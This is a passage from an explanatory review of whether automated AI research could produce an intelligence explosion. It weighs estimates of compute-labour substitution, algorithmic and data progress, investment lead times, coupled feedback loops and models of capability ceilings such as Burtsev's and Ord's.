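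Even the finding that compute and labour are substitutes is fragile. Whitfill and Wu report qualitatively similar results in all their robustness checks, but pricing compute differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That is slightly below the threshold of one, though too close to tell which side the true value is on. The estimate for 2020 onwards is 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The estimate from the version with large experiments stays near or below zero throughout.

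The middle case, σ = 1, has no ceiling but still makes acceleration much harder. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI spends about two-thirds of its research budget on compute and the rest on researchers. Their growth rates for OpenAI's compute, its staff and the efficiency of language models imply a return to research of about 0.96, just below the threshold of one. But if AI multiplies only labour, that return has to be multiplied by labour's weight of one-third, which gives 0.32. The same correction brings all their other estimates below one, including those that started above it.

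### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many software innovations each group produces. They also suggest scaling experiments, which would check whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, compute is less of a bottleneck. But a full test would need a training run at frontier scale, which very few organisations can afford.

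Cunningham and colleagues also propose randomising the amount of research labour, and suggest using AI labour instead of people to cut the cost. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling an input is probably too small a change to show whether σ is high or low, though. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2. That difference would be hard for a manager to judge, and hard to detect in an experiment with a few dozen teams. With ten times the labour, the gains are 82 and 333 per cent. An experiment on that scale would be very expensive with human researchers, which is a good reason to run it with AI systems.

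### Would a past σ hold in an explosion?

Economists have many estimates of σ for labour and physical capital in other industries. Epoch AI has used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software-driven explosion would soon end. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that a value of about 0.7 would cap software progress at around six times today's pace, and that the usual range of estimates gives caps between 2 and 100 times. He thinks the true cap for AI research is higher.

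His most persuasive objection is that the industrial estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of only about two. An explosion would raise the ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. As the doubling example above shows, formulas that nearly agree after a doubling can differ a thousandfold later.

σ may also be higher in the long run than in the short run. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers, they initially get in one another's way, but over time the factory can reorganise to make use of them. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work within weeks, and that they would have plenty of ways to save compute. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and test ideas on small models before extrapolating to large ones. A washing-machine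 factory has no good equivalent of a small-scale test.

The industrial estimates also measure the effect of more workers, whereas an explosion would involve smarter and faster ones too. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times. This is only the opinion of eight people, but a manufacturing study could not detect such an effect.

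Davidson's argument about the number of experiments is less convincing. He argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supposedly fixed input can grow. But if the experiments have to be close to the size of the largest training run, Whitfill and Wu's objection applies, because a more efficient algorithm improves the experiment and the training run equally and their ratio stays the same. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments must have fallen over the past decade, but algorithmic progress did not slow down. This counts against the view that these experiments are essential, but only indirectly, since global totals do not show how many experiments the leading labs ran.

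Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, and that within this range compute would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The formula implies a larger role for compute. With equal weights and a thousand times the labour, research effort rises about 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and about 32-fold if σ is 1, which is already a threefold gap. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a large explosion, which he defines as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. He describes the post as hastily written.

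### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Compute could hold the loop back even if nobody needed it for experiments, because some algorithms are much better than their predecessors only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the components had each saved less than half of the compute. After adding published estimates for methods they couldn't test, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

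Much of the rest seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design they replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a more demanding level. When this trend is extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch from the LSTM to an early form of Transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two factors make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

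The evidence supports the direction of this effect better than its size. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and it is sensitive to how steeply the LSTM improves with scale. Researchers have also spent far less effort on tuning large LSTMs, so some of the gap may come from poor settings.

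If the effect is real, historical estimates of algorithmic efficiency include gains that came from hardware. Gundlach and colleagues consider a lab that trains the same kind of model at a larger scale each year and discovers nothing new. The lab's algorithms seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but show no improvement when compared with an ordinary Transformer. An estimate of the return to research based on the LSTM comparison would therefore be too high for a lab with fixed compute.

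Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case in an appendix. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, A × T. They replace it with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose that T stays at 100. As A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000, exactly as it would under the usual assumption. After that, further gains in A add nothing, and capability stays at T², or 10,000. The path from efficiency to capability to research effort then has zero strength, and the direct path can't sustain acceleration alone if β is positive. Doubling T to 200 would raise capability to 40,000 if the algorithms for it were already available, so investment in chips could restart progress.

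They also give a reason to doubt that a fixed-compute world would look like this. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little incentive to find methods that work best when compute is scarce, and could not have tested any that needed vastly more compute than anyone had. AI researchers working with fixed chips would look for ways to get more from small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

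This reply is plausible but untested, and past evidence gives it limited support. Academic researchers had small budgets throughout the period, yet Gundlach and colleagues find that efficiency at the smallest scales improved more slowly than hardware did. However, many of those academics presumably hoped that the leading labs would adopt their methods, so they may not have been designing them specifically for small scale.

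### Data

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is the improvement left after accounting for compute, so it includes gains from better training data. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this makes the name misleading. If he is right, millions of AI researchers looking for cleverer algorithms would be working on the part of the problem that has contributed least to progress.

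In an experiment described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han separately measured the gains from better model design and better data. They replaced GPT-2's design with that of OLMo-2, a later open model, and replaced a 2019 collection of web pages with a larger, more carefully filtered one from 2025. Better data accounted for most of the improvement, but they say it would be naive to conclude that model research was therefore much less important.

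GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so this comparison leaves out the switch to the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with most progress. That may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Both find that most changes to the model itself after the switch brought small improvements. They may still disagree about data's contribution. Gundlach and colleagues did no data experiments of their own, and cite a study in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three.

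The effect on the loop depends on where better data comes from. AI can do the research work of filtering web pages, although Cunningham and colleagues suspect that this gives a one-time boost. They think the supply of data for later stages of training could grow more easily, since AI systems could help design the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Data on how people do their jobs is harder to expand. If AI needs millions of recorded examples of every job, collecting them might take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines this possibility, among other objections, and concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion without preventing it.

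A shortage of job data might also limit the loop's effects elsewhere without slowing the loop itself. The loop depends only on AI getting better at AI research, much of which consists of coding and optimisation problems whose results a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without broader abilities doing the same, if those abilities depended on scarce data and so gained less and less from better algorithms.

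### Research taste

Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill they often call taste. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues that this need for judgement will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He accepts that AI has become central to building AI, but claims that the process wastes more and more effort as it grows.

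One reason Lambert gives is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. During his doctorate there was great excitement about AutoML, software that automatically searches for better model designs, but it never changed his job. Another reason is that agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and people have to supervise the agents. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents and perhaps something out of thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He adds that executives will still decide who gets billions of dollars of compute, though he considers this a minor source of friction.

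Friction only changes the long-run outcome if it gets worse as the effort grows. If a third of AI labour were wasted at every scale, progress would be slower, but λ and β would not change, so the loop would still accelerate or slow down under the same conditions. Lambert's argument holds only if the wasted share rises with the number of agents, which amounts to a lower λ. If β is 0.5, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 would turn accelerating growth into slowing growth. Estimates of λ from human research might not reveal this, since ten thousand people differ from one another more than ten thousand copies of one model do.

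A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues gives him some support. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train in the shortest time. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, much sooner than returns to human labour did. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem.

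The evidence on judgement is less favourable to Lambert. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50 per cent of the time. In April 2026, a month after Lambert's essay, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 64 per cent. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a win rate gives every decision equal weight. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that one change of architecture produced most of a decade's gains, a model could win most such comparisons and still miss the few decisions that matter most.

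## Do revenue and investment keep the loop going?

A lab that runs short of chips can buy more if its AI earns enough, or if investors expect it to. This adds a second feedback loop to the one through research. Better AI brings in more money, which pays for the compute and data that produce better AI.

Cunningham and colleagues describe this economic loop at two scales. For a single company, output means revenue, which the company can spend on chips without much affecting their price. For a whole economy, output means gross domestic product (GDP), which AI raises by making work more productive. They think the company-sized loop is obviously running already and could speed up capability even if AI had little effect on GDP. But the argument is weaker for all the labs together, because one lab can outbid another for chips, while the industry gets more only when factories make more.

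AI companies' revenue has grown roughly threefold a year, with exceptions such as Anthropic, but outside investors still pay for most of what the labs spend. The strength of the loop therefore depends on how much more investors will put in when capability improves, and Cunningham and colleagues say credible estimates of this are still missing. Investors can pay for compute years before customers do, which makes the loop faster. But if investors became more pessimistic, the loop could weaken even while the technology was improving as fast as ever.

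### How long each step takes

A better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as someone has tested it. New compute takes longer, and the larger the order, the longer the wait. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

| What the lab needs | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
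| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. Investors will probably pay for one tenfold increase at a time and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next, because the returns on a thousandfold increase are too uncertain to fund it all at once. As lead times grow, that evidence takes longer to arrive. In 2025, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, its compute would be worth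 a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the accumulated delays to push this back to around 2035.

Some of these lead times can shrink. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and investors might not need to wait for sales figures if benchmarks became better at predicting them. Epoch AI expects such measures to reduce the slowdown without preventing it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is still growing 3.3-fold a year. That rate shows no slowdown, but companies planned much of this capacity years earlier, so it is a poor guide to what the next stage will require.

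Adoption may be the slowest step. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, or less than 0.3 per cent a year. If they are right, the economy-wide loop will be very weak for some time. People also seem to get much more value from chatbots than they pay for, and the excess gives AI companies no revenue to spend on chips.

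### Two loops that would each fade can accelerate together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses growth when several quantities feed into one another. The growth exponent p is no longer enough to describe this growth, because each quantity affects the others' growth as well as its own.

Take software efficiency and compute, with invented figures for how much a one per cent rise in each would increase the speed at which both grow:

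| | One per cent more software efficiency | One per cent more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| Speed of compute growth | +0.5% | +0.6% |

Software and compute would each grow more and more slowly if the other were fixed, because software's growth exponent would be 0.5 and compute's would be 0.6.

If both grow, software efficiency by 10 per cent a year and compute by 11 per cent, the speed of software progress rises by 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 11, or 10.5 per cent a year. That is more than software efficiency's own 10 per cent growth, so its percentage growth rate rises. The speed of compute growth rises by 0.5 × 10 + 0.6 × 11, or 11.6 per cent a year, which is also more than compute's own 11 per cent. Both accelerate because each loop makes up for what the other lacks.

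The four figures form what mathematicians call a matrix. For a matrix like this one, there is a mix of growth rates that keeps its proportions over time, here about 10 to 11. In that mix, the speed of each quantity grows by the same multiple of the quantity's own growth rate. The multiple is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, and it plays the part that p plays for a single quantity. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above one. In the example it is

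0.55 + √(0.05² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.05

where 0.55 is the average of the two own effects and 0.05 is the distance of each from that average.

As a shortcut, when two quantities' own effects are both below one, growth accelerates if the product of their cross effects is larger than the product of their shortfalls from one. Software falls short by 0.5 and compute by 0.4, so the product of the shortfalls is 0.2. The cross effects are 0.5 each, and their product is 0.25, so growth accelerates. If the cross effects were 0.4 each, their product would be 0.16, the eigenvalue would be about 0.95, and growth would slow down.

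The eigenvalue describes long-run behaviour, which may take a long time to appear if one of the loops starts slowly. If software efficiency initially triples each year and compute grows 3.4-fold, growth accelerates from the start and the model reaches a singularity after about 17 years. If compute initially grows by only 10 per cent a year, the eigenvalue is still 1.05, but compute growth contributes much less to software progress. Software growth then slows for nearly ten years, to about 44 per cent a year, before speeding up. Anyone measuring software progress during that period would probably conclude that it was fizzling out.

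In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The model produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, much as in Tadepalli's model. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it doesn't predict when that will happen. Six years is also barely longer than Epoch AI allows for planning and building one new chip factory, so much of the acceleration would have to come from software and from factories that already exist or are under construction.

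Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to AI and split it into three parts, which must add up to more than one:

- the research loop, in which better algorithms raise capability and capability improves research
- a loop in which income buys training compute and data, which raise capability directly
- a loop in which income buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which improves the algorithms.

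Suppose the three parts are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 (again, invented figures). They total 0.9, so growth slows. The second and third parts are both proportional to how strongly output responds to capability. If that response doubled, the total would be 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2, and growth would accelerate even though research had become no easier to automate. The second part could even exceed one by itself, without better algorithms, if more compute and data raised output enough to pay for still more of both.

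The condition requires five elasticities that the research loop alone does not, and nobody knows their real values. Cunningham and colleagues leave the full economic version for future work, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They also assume that when an economy produces one per cent more, it adds compute and data one per cent faster, which would be hard to achieve soon if chip factories were already at full capacity.

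### How much would anyone invest?

Earlier models of AI and the economy made very different assumptions about investment. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) was an early formal model of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In that model, AI can do more tasks as effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises. Automation then speeds up hardware and software research as well as the production of goods. Davidson assumed that spending on training would grow steadily at first, then much faster once AI's economic value became obvious. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

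GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, has no such rule. It calculates the best possible investment for an economy in which people can foresee what AI will do. By this calculation, the world should invest $25 trillion in AI today, a little over a fifth of its annual output, so spending surges at the start. Epoch AI calls this prediction dubious. GATE does not explicitly represent steps that have to happen one after another, such as building a power plant before switching on the data centre it supplies.

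Real investors have been far more cautious. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. They may have been wrong, but GATE's answer depends on confidence about returns that nobody had. Davidson's rule seems closer to how people behave, since it lets investors respond to evidence. But the modeller has to guess how strongly they will respond, with little past experience to go on.

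### Running out of GDP

Even very confident investors would eventually run out of money. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute at roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, about 2.2 times as much as a year earlier. If that spending kept growing at the same rate while the world economy, now about $115 trillion a year, grew by 3 per cent a year, OpenAI's compute would take up one per cent of world output after six years and all of it after twelve. Spending growth therefore has to slow at some point unless AI makes the whole economy grow at a similar rate.

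Cunningham and colleagues call this possibility "running out of GDP", after a paper by one of them, the economist Basil Halperin, which they listed as forthcoming in September 2026. The limit applies to growth in spending. Compute could grow somewhat faster than spending as long as chips kept delivering more computation per dollar.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. This is Jones's equation with experimental compute in place of research labour. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Halving the growth rate of all compute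 therefore halves the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon.

They combined the model with OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2029 if the trend up to 2025 continued, but in 2033 with the projected slowdown. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the slowdown would delay the one-month horizon by seven years. This delay is longer because the 80 per cent horizon starts further behind, so more of the remaining progress must come after compute growth has slowed.

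The half of the model that links training compute to capability has better support than the other half. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods barely change with size. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose in nearly a straight line with training compute. A single slope for both families explained about 91 per cent of the variation, or 95 per cent after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seem to shrink slightly at the highest levels of compute.

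The test does not show that algorithmic progress would slow in step with compute. Historical data can't show it either, because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year regardless of compute, halving the logarithmic growth rate of training compute (from 4.5-fold a year to about 2.1-fold) would reduce growth in the time horizon by only about 29 per cent.

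Automating AI research could shrink the effect further, but Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a software-only singularity by assumption. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, expects limits on compute to slow growth in time horizons somewhat and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. It also says AI will likely automate a substantial amount of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would bring the one-month horizon sooner. Slower compute growth would therefore mean slower AI progress only if the research loop is fairly weak or depends heavily on new chips.

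### Spending and opposition so far

Investment in AI has become large enough to show up in national statistics. Excluding data centres and information-processing technology, US GDP grew at an annual rate of just 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman reported in Fortune (2025). The economy would not necessarily have stagnated without AI, because some of the money and workers would have gone into something else.

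Bivens, in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, doubts the popular claim that AI spending alone kept the United States out of recession. US GDP grew by 2.2 per cent over 2025, below the previous five years' average of 2.4 per cent, and the annual rate fell to 1.4 per cent in the last quarter. Bivens attributes part of that fall to government cuts and a shutdown. The figures show no overall acceleration, though AI may have raised growth a little while other things lowered it.

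An investment boom would not by itself show that the economic loop was working, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. The loop can sustain itself only if revenue from the AI is enough to pay for the next data centre. Until then, the spending depends on investors' expectations.

Money isn't always enough to get a data centre built. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, enough to pay for three to eight of the very large data centres in Epoch AI's estimates. Some developers will presumably build elsewhere, so the lasting loss of compute may be smaller, but finding another site takes time.

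National politics could also interrupt the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite the Trump administration's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview, after it had taken a much more permissive approach, as a reason to take political barriers more seriously. They argue that even small obstacles to deploying models would slow revenue growth and so further scaling. Different obstacles would affect different parts of the loop. If a lab can't release a finished model, it loses the revenue but can still use the model for its own research. If it has to stop training, its research suffers directly. If it has to stop using its best models internally, even the software loop may stall, however many chips the lab has.

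### Research ability without economic output

AI could get rapidly better at AI research without improving as much at other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help with AI research narrow capabilities, and those that raise economic output broad capabilities. The loop through GDP depends on broad capabilities, so if mainly narrow ones improve, AI research could accelerate while the economy hardly changes.

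Suppose the growth exponent for algorithmic efficiency is 1.1, so efficiency growth accelerates. At first, a one per cent gain in efficiency raises broad capabilities by one per cent, but this effect shrinks by 0.2 per cent with every further one per cent gain in efficiency. Subtracting 0.2 from 1.1 gives 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth of broad capabilities slows even as the growth of algorithmic efficiency speeds up.

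Besides the scarcity of data on other jobs, slow feedback could cause this. It may take months to find out whether a business decision was good, so AI that learns by trial and error would improve more slowly at such work than at coding.

When an AI's broad capabilities are weak, both of the income-related parts of the three-part condition shrink. The research loop then has to exceed one almost on its own, while scarce compute weakens it. Extra revenue might have solved the shortage by paying for more chips, but an AI that is good mainly at improving algorithms may not earn enough.

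Companies pay for coding tools, so even a narrow capability like coding can earn a lot. That might keep the company-sized loop going for a while, since one lab can grow very fast by taking a larger share of spending on software. It would not keep the economy-wide loop going. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, finds that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth, about ten times as fast as today's, when AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. AI that could do only research on algorithms, or even all of software development, would replace human labour in far fewer tasks than that.

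The gap between narrow and broad capabilities may also close by itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system working only to improve benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning after deployment. Such a system could learn other jobs much as a new employee does, with far less need for recorded data. The economic loop might then strengthen suddenly, after years of faster research with little effect on GDP.

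## Can growth run away for a time and then settle?

In models with a constant growth exponent p, growth that starts accelerating keeps accelerating forever. But the strength of the feedback probably changes. It increases as AI automates more of the research, and decreases as inputs become scarce and problems get harder. Growth could therefore speed up for some years and then slow down.

### A frontier that gets harder to approach

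Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, assumes that present research methods can raise AI capability, x, only as far as a frontier, X. He measures x by the resources AI needs to do a fixed set of tasks to the same standard, so x rises as AI needs fewer resources. Because the scale is logarithmic, a steady rise in x means that the resources needed fall by a constant percentage in each period.

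The speed at which x rises is a product of three factors:

speed = baseline productivity × ease of research × AI feedback

Baseline productivity depends on outside inputs such as staff and funding. Ease of research falls as x approaches X. AI feedback grows with x, because better AI makes research more productive.

Some of AI's potential contribution to the next model is lost. Its code may fail an evaluation, for example, or nobody may find time to review it. Burtsev calls the share that reaches the next model "operational closure". A lab full of autonomous agents can have lower closure than a lab with many human reviewers if most of the agents' output is unusable and the reviewers work efficiently.

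The reproduction number compares the surviving feedback with the growing difficulty:

reproduction number = χa / h

Here a is how strong the feedback would be if nothing were lost, χ is the share of that feedback that survives, and h is hardening, the rate at which research gets harder as x rises. If the number is above one, a small gain in capability speeds research up by more than the added difficulty slows it down, so the next gain comes sooner. Hiring more people speeds up progress but doesn't change the number unless it also changes a, χ or h.

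If a, χ and h were constant, this would be the earlier model in which AI does all the research, and the reproduction number would be the return to research, λ/β. The main difference is that Burtsev's hardening depends on how close the frontier is. In his scenarios, x is 0 today, the frontier is at 1, and hardening is 2/(1 − x), which equals 2 today, 4 at the halfway point and 20 at x = 0.9. Because hardening grows without limit near the frontier and the surviving feedback can never exceed a, the reproduction number must fall below one before x reaches 1, however strong the feedback is.

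The reproduction number can still rise at first, because Burtsev assumes that the surviving share starts at 0.5 and climbs quickly towards 1 as AI improves. If a is 3, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, passes 1 at about x = 0.11, peaks at 1.06 near x = 0.2 and drops below 1 again at x = 0.3.

### Five scenarios

Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8. He assumes that AGI would take 24 years without feedback, and that an improvement takes half a year to feed back into research. The scenarios differ only in the value of a. The peak values in the table follow from his formula.

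| Scenario | a | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

With smooth scaling, the reproduction number stays far below one, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years and AGI by less than three. Superintelligence moves more because the feedback has had longer to build up by then, and because any percentage gain in speed saves more years where research is slowest. According to the formulas without the half-year delay, feedback makes research 24 per cent faster at the AGI threshold and 44 per cent faster at the superintelligence threshold.

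The weak scenario shows even more clearly that most of the effect doesn't come from the reproduction number crossing one. While the number is above one, the speed of progress rises by only about 2 per cent, again leaving out the delay. The number is below one for the whole stretch between AGI and superintelligence, yet this stretch takes 12 years instead of 72, because the feedback still offsets most of the hardening. Research runs roughly four to nine times as fast as it would at the same capability without AI's help.

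The reproduction number stays above one all the way from AGI to superintelligence only in the rapid scenario. That transition takes less time than the half-year delay, so the AI contributing to it predates the AGI threshold. Even then, growth slows soon afterwards, and capability approaches the same frontier as in the other scenarios, because feedback changes only how soon capability gets close to it.

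These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the value of a, the speed at which closure rises and the shape of the hardening curve to produce different kinds of behaviour, and he says that no direct evidence constrains them. The dates also depend heavily on where the thresholds are placed. Moving the superintelligence threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 would cut the gap without feedback by more than half, to 32 years.

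Burtsev based the 24-year baseline on surveys of experts, including one of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. Many of these experts presumably allowed for AI's help with research when they gave their dates. Using their answers as a timeline without feedback, then adding feedback, would count that help twice and make the accelerated scenarios too early.

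### Growth spurts

Weak links can also end an acceleration if AI improves only part of what goes into a model. Cunningham and colleagues think this limit is very likely to apply to some degree, and would probably cause growth spurts.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes, both of them necessary, and that their compute costs add up. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, overall efficiency A is given by

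1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the two processes use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute needed to 55 per cent of what it was, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even unlimited progress could only double overall efficiency, because the first process would still need all of its original compute.

The cap is higher if AI can improve the larger process. If that process uses 90 per cent of the compute, overall efficiency can rise tenfold, but growth stops accelerating well before then. Suppose, as an invented example, that progress on this process speeds up by 0.5 per cent for each one per cent gain in its own efficiency, and by a further 0.8 per cent for each one per cent gain in overall efficiency. Growth in overall efficiency then accelerates only until overall efficiency has risen by two-thirds, when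 a further sixfold gain is still possible. After that, growth slows because the process that AI can improve uses a shrinking share of the compute.

A process that can be improved may also have a low ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already achieve 50 per cent of the chip's potential, they can only get twice as good. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again.

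They expect AI to help most with changes that are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's gains to one change of architecture. If that is right, AI could produce an impressive spurt of progress on easily checked work, followed by a long wait for progress on architecture. The spurt would resume if AI learned to develop new architectures too.

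### Which ceiling comes first?

A frontier like Burtsev's could be any of the ceilings that Ord lists in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The table shows what might raise each one.

| Ceiling | What could raise it |
|---|---|
| The limits of intelligence itself | Nothing |
| The most that one solar system's resources could support | Expansion to other stars |
| The best possible silicon chip | A different kind of hardware |
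| The best possible neural network | A different learning method |
| What the training data can teach | New data, including data on skills that people can't put into words |
| Weaknesses in the AI that starts the process | A better starting system |

People discussing an intelligence explosion sometimes assume that it would stop only at the first of these ceilings, and so treat the resulting AI as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Ord objects that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could lose a game stacked against it. If explosions stop at lower ceilings, two that began from different systems could end at quite different levels.

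Ord adds a ceiling to the equation by subtracting a damping term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels growth. The damping could come from running out of possible improvements, or from the difficulty of managing an ever larger and more complicated system. In the second case, growth might stop long before the system was as good as it could be.

A damped explosion can look like an undamped one until almost the end. Take the earlier singular example, dA/dt = A², in which A starts at 1 and becomes infinite after one year. Adding a damping term gives

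dA/dt = A² − A⁴/1,000,000

which has a stable fixed point at A = 1,000. When A reaches 100, nearly four days before the year is up, its speed is still 99 per cent of what it would be without damping. About four days later, A has reached 990 and growth is almost over. As with early data on logistic growth, measurements up to A = 100 would give almost no clue to where growth was going to stop.

### How far could software go?

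In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate the size of an explosion that is driven by software alone and begins when AI can fully automate AI research. They give about a 60 per cent chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means the progress made in a year at recent rates, including the contribution of growing compute.

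These are very large gains for software to make without more chips. If training compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, three years of progress multiplies effective compute by about 2,500, and ten years by about 200 billion. So even an explosion that hit a limit within a year could leave AI far more capable than it was at the start.

The probabilities depend on how much further software can improve, which is perhaps the hardest thing in the model to estimate. In a discussion of the paper, a co-author said he had interviewed people about how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, then asked others to review the answers. He called the resulting limits especially speculative. He also agreed it was fair to criticise the simulation for not using a much wider range of limits, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. If the range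 also extended further downwards, early plateaus would become more likely.

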